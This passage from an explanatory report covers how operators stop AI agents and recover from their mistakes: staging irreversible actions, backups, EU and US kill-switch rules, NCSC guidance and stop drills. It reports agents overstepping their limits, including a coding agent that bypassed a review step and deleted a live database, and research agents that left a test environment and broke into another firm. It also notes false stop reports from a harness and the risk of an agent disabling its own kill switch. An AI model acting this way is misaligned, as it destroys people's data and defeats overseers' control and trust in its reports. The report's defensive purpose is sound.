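A safer approach is *staging*: the agent does the reversible work first, and the software holds the irreversible actions until everything else has passed its checks. Suppose a customer's rental car breaks down and the agent has to change the booking, refund one day's rent and email the customer. With staging, the work would go like this:

1. The agent changes the booking in a working copy, prepares the refund and drafts the email.
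2. A program or a person checks all three together.
3. The software saves the booking and submits the refund.
4. Once the payment service has accepted the refund, the software sends the email.

If the check fails, the software discards everything before anyone outside sees it. If the payment service rejects the refund, the firm can restore the booking, and the customer hasn't received a false promise.

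Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built staging into software that sits between an agent and its tools. The software sorts effects into those it can hold back, those that happen at once but can be reversed, and those that are irreversible. It releases the held effects, including the irreversible ones, only when the work succeeds. If the work fails, it discards what it was holding and, where possible, compensates for the reversible effects that have already happened. It also waits until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive, so that two agents don't act on the same booking with different information. The software adds only microseconds to each tool call, although a held action still has to wait for the rest of the work.

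*Atomix* reports that this prevents irreversible actions from being released early if the software has classified them correctly. That condition is hard to meet. A developer who had read about Railway's 48-hour delay could reasonably have labelled volume deletion as reversible, which was wrong for the route the agent took. When nobody is sure how an action behaves, it is safer to label it irreversible, because wrongly doing so only causes a delay, while wrongly labelling an action reversible can lead to the loss of a database.

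*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a whole agent run as one transaction. If the run fails its conditions, the software must roll back or compensate for the run's effects so that no invalid ones remain. No software can guarantee this for an email that has already been sent. *Cordon* (2026) takes a more careful approach, holding outside effects until the software has checked the whole task and treating them as unrecoverable once released.

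Other systems focus on recovery after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's actions and uses a severity score to decide whether to reverse a group of them. *POLAR* (2026) objects that STRATUS and SagaLLM let people examine the recovery path only after the agent has acted. *POLAR* instead estimates how reversible an action is beforehand and shows its possible side effects. The estimate is most valuable for real actions, because an operator can refuse one that cannot be undone.

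Staging can't cover every task. If the agent has to email a garage to ask whether a replacement car is available, it needs the reply before it can continue, so the software can't hold that email until the end. A developer could require approval for such emails, or restrict them to enquiries that commit the firm to nothing.

Staging, like Khan's gate, covers only the actions that pass through it. Railway already let customers review changes before they took effect, but PocketOS's agent bypassed that review by sending a request directly. Terraform offers a similar preview, which Grigorev had left to the agent. He now reads each plan and runs every command himself. This is slower, but the plan would have listed his live database among the deletions.

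### What recovery costs

Delay makes some routine work worse. A 48-hour wait before deletion helps when the deletion was a mistake, but a firm removing leaked customer data needs it gone at once. A held email can go out of date, as an approval can after a long pause.

Recovery also depends on keeping old copies long enough. For a backup to help,

*time to notice + time to start the restore < time the good copy survives*

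Replit keeps a continuous history of a production database for seven days by default, and customers can choose as little as six hours. Six hours would be too short for an error made in the evening that nobody notices until morning. On some plans customers can choose 28 days, but a longer history takes more storage, which Replit charges for. Daily backups are usually cheaper, though restoring one can lose almost a day of changes.

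A copy also has to survive the event that destroys the original. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, so its destroy command can't remove them. Every night, software spends 20 to 30 minutes building a new database from the latest backup, then runs a simple query to confirm that it works. He also pays about 10% more for cloud services because he upgraded his support plan during the emergency to get a faster reply.

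The least obvious harm from restoring a database is the loss of other people's work. Suppose an agent corrupts 200 prices in a shop's database at 10:00, and staff notice at 14:00, after customers have placed 90 more orders. Restoring the database to 9:59 corrects the prices but deletes those orders, even though the shop has already charged the customers. Replit warns that a restore replaces the live data and that the user can then restore to an earlier time but not a later one, so mistyping the time could make the loss worse.

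The shop would do better to restore the old data into a separate database and copy back only the 200 prices. Someone then has to decide what to do about the orders placed at the wrong price. PocketOS's customers may have faced a similar job. They worked from the three-month-old copy for part of the weekend, and any bookings they entered there would have been missing from the database that Railway recovered.

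## Stop duties in law and in official guidance

Operators have mostly decided for themselves how to stop their agents and recover from mistakes. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States now want to require some way to stop an AI system. Their rules deal mainly with the stop itself, and much less with the emails, payments and deletions that may come before it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

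The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, places many of its duties on *high-risk* systems. These include some AI used for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency dispatch, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery and lifts. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use and can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a ...".

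The Act does not define a safe state. In machine safety, the term means a condition in which the equipment endangers nobody. Switching off the power does not always produce a safe state, because a robot arm holding a heavy part overhead may drop it when it loses power.

Software can have the same problem. Suppose an ambulance service uses an agent to rank emergency calls and send out crews. Killing the agent's process would prevent further mistakes, but nobody would be handling the calls still in the queue. To reach a safe state, the software would have to pass those calls to human dispatchers, show them which crews were already on the road, and find out whether the last order had gone through. This takes longer than killing the process, so the software should block new dispatches first, then hand over the calls.

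Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt, and it requires these abilities only as far as appropriate and proportionate. It also requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. That is easy while the output is a ranking on a screen, but if an ambulance has already driven to the wrong address, a dispatcher can redirect it but can't recover the lost minutes.

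The article's strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. The requirement works like an approval pause, so it can prevent a wrongful arrest without anyone having to react in time.

The ability to use tools does not by itself make an agent high-risk under the Act. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under Article 14, but a shop's refund agent or a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database probably would not.

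The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses and in August 2027 for products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Three American proposals

None of the three main American proposals currently obliges a company to install a stop.

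| Proposal | Who would need a stop | Who would decide to use it | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House of Representatives) | Large companies that offer the most expensive AI systems | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by order | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Companies that sell advanced AI models in the United States | The company | A senator blocked fast passage on 16 September |
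| California executive order | Developers of *frontier models*, the most advanced ones, if the state changes its law | Left to later recommendations | Recommendations due on 16 November |

The House bill is the most detailed. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

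Each company would have to be able to shut the system down, cut off all users or a single account, and stop *inference*, the computation that produces a model's output. Stopping inference prevents every agent that relies on the model from making new decisions, but a tool call already under way, such as the kettle mailing, would continue.

The bill defines an AI system broadly enough that "shut down" might include stopping a harness that the AI company runs, but the company would still have no control over a harness on a customer's computer.

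The Secretary could order a halt only after consulting two other senior officials and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct counts as a covered incident if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control count regardless of the amount of damage. The company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order, and the government would then check. The order would remain in force during an appeal, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

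An order that needs several officials to confer cannot prevent a nine-second deletion, but it might shorten an incident that lasts for days. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, however, because it excludes conduct during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in. That exclusion might not apply, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill's revenue threshold might also have excluded the attack, because it counts money earned from the technology concerned and the attack involved research models. The sponsors' copy is stamped 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so they may not have had such a case in mind.

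The bill would not require anyone to reverse or compensate for what a system had done. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its *telemetry* (the automatic records of its operation), which could help investigators identify what needed repair. The company would also have to report an incident to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it. Replit's default database history lasts only seven days, so a customer who first learned of a fault from such a report could be too late to restore the data.

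The Secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup. Moving the service to a backup comes closest to Article 14's safe state, because the service keeps running without the faulty system.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his AI kill switch bill quickly. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he wanted companies, not the government, to control the switch. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy said another study could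 cause further delay.

Paul's objection blocked only the fast route to passage, but the ordinary route looked no more promising. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cites Associated Press interviews in which members of both parties expected no AI bill to advance. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the House bill as in committee. Lieu had said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first.

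California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his order on 18 September. State officials and outside experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom as saying that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to". The order does not itself require a kill switch, and any new duty on companies would normally need a further decision by the state legislature.

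The most useful part of the order may be its plan for testing. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists a proposal that an independent organization keep verifying that the switch works. Such tests could catch false reports of a stop, like those from Joshi's harness.

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down models they directly controlled. One of his reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), was that the bill exempted smaller models, which could also be dangerous. The same objection applies to a kill switch required only for frontier models. At PocketOS, anyone who held the access token could delete the database, so an agent running a much smaller model could have done the same damage.

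### Cutting the network and the link to the model

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, published legally non-binding advice on securing agents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that organizations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly.

An opinion article in Gulf News explains more fully what that involves. In its paraphrase, emergency controls may need to stop the agents' own processes, restrict network access, and break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. This fits the technical measures described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, which include separating, where possible, the agent's program from the service that runs the model. An operator can then cut the connection between the two.

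Cutting the link to the model prevents new decisions, while cutting the network keeps a running tool from reaching the mail server or the payment service. If the kettle mailing runs on the shop's own computer, cutting that computer's connection stops the remaining emails within moments, even if the tool handles cancel requests badly. If an outside company has already accepted the whole mailing, neither cut will stop it.

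The NCSC also recommends blocking network connections by default and allowing only those the task requires. DIGIT describes a four-level scale, from unrestricted access at the bottom to no external network and a locally hosted model at the top. The top level prevents an agent from emailing a customer by accident, but also from doing most of a shop's work. The operator would also need a way to stop the local model, since there is no outside connection to cut.

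Someone must have the authority to stop a running agent. The NCSC's May guidance, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, advised organizations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it. Assigning these roles in advance shortens the time it takes to decide whether to stop the agent.

### CrowdStrike's kill switch

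On 3 November 2026, the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch, which works with Falcon Guardian, its software for monitoring agents inside an organization. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, security staff can use AI Kill Switch to terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting, and cut off its access to the organization's network.

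On paper, this does more than kill a process. The block on restarting addresses Perez's warning that a halted program may start again, at least on machines that CrowdStrike's software covers. Cutting the network connection matches part of the NCSC's advice and should limit what an agent can do if its process survives. But the customer still has to provide Article 14's safe state, for example by having human dispatchers ready to take over from the ambulance agent.

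The Indian Express quoted George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, as saying that people building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". This is exaggerated, because OpenClaw had a working stop command when Summer Yue needed one in February. The product's main attraction is probably that it lets security staff stop an agent that someone else in the organization started.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another cybersecurity company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than "knowing which one to stop, in time". He added that staff have to prove afterwards what the agent did. OpenAI's slow response on 19 July supports his first point. Responders first had to work out which evaluation was responsible, so a faster kill command would have saved little time.

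Parnes's point does not fit every case. The PocketOS deletion was too fast to interrupt, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff knew which evaluation was responsible but let it continue. A company that buys a kill switch therefore also needs good monitoring, a rule for uncertain cases, and limits on actions that happen too fast to catch.

### Feasibility and disrupted services

In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, calls a universal kill switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. His objection is strong against a switch meant to stop every copy of a model, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without its developer. It is weaker against the House bill, which mainly concerns services that a company hosts and can therefore turn off. Rebholz recommends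 that organizations control their own agents and defend their systems against other people's agents.

Even a feasible shutdown can do harm if hospitals, banks or utilities depend on the model. IT Brew also asks whether the software vendor or the customer's own technology chief should have the power to order a shutdown. A vendor can act against an agent that its customer hasn't noticed, but may not know what else will fail when the agent stops. The customer knows its own operations better but can't stop the same fault elsewhere. The House bill would require companies to be able to suspend a single account, which causes less disruption than a full shutdown when the problem is confined to one customer.

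An agent could also disable its own kill switch. The House bill would make interference with a shutdown a covered incident, but that triggers a response only after the switch has failed. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the switch and its credentials on systems the agent cannot reach.

Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests using credentials that expire. An agent with one-hour credentials that it cannot renew loses access within an hour, even if nobody can find it or has noticed a problem. This is too slow to prevent a nine-second deletion. He also recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, so that staff can revoke the agent's access without locking that person out.

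### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire proposes that organizations test whether an agent stops when told to before giving it any access to their systems. In a *stand-down drill*, staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. If several agents will work as a team, staff should test them together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group is able to do.

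Both checks are necessary because an idle agent with a valid password can start work again, and an agent that has lost its passwords may have left a job running on another company's server.

The shop could run a drill by sending the kettle mailing to 600 test addresses of its own. An employee would press Stop after one minute, and staff would count the emails that arrived afterwards. If emails kept arriving for 40 seconds, about 80 would have gone out after Stop was pressed. Staff would then try each of the agent's credentials, look for leftover processes and open approval requests, and restart the computer to see whether anything resumed. The 40-second delay is the most useful result because the shop can compare it with the time before each action's commit point.

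One successful drill proves little if the stop depends on the model. A model that stops 80% of the time, as Gemini did in one of Munirathinam's tests, would pass five drills in a row about a third of the time. Even 20 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. A stop enforced by the harness should be more predictable, but it also needs repeated tests.

The drill should also be held when the systems are busy, because stop commands can take much longer to arrive, as they did in the tests by Zhan and colleagues. A shop that held its drill on a quiet morning could badly underestimate how many emails would go out before a stop took effect during a sale.
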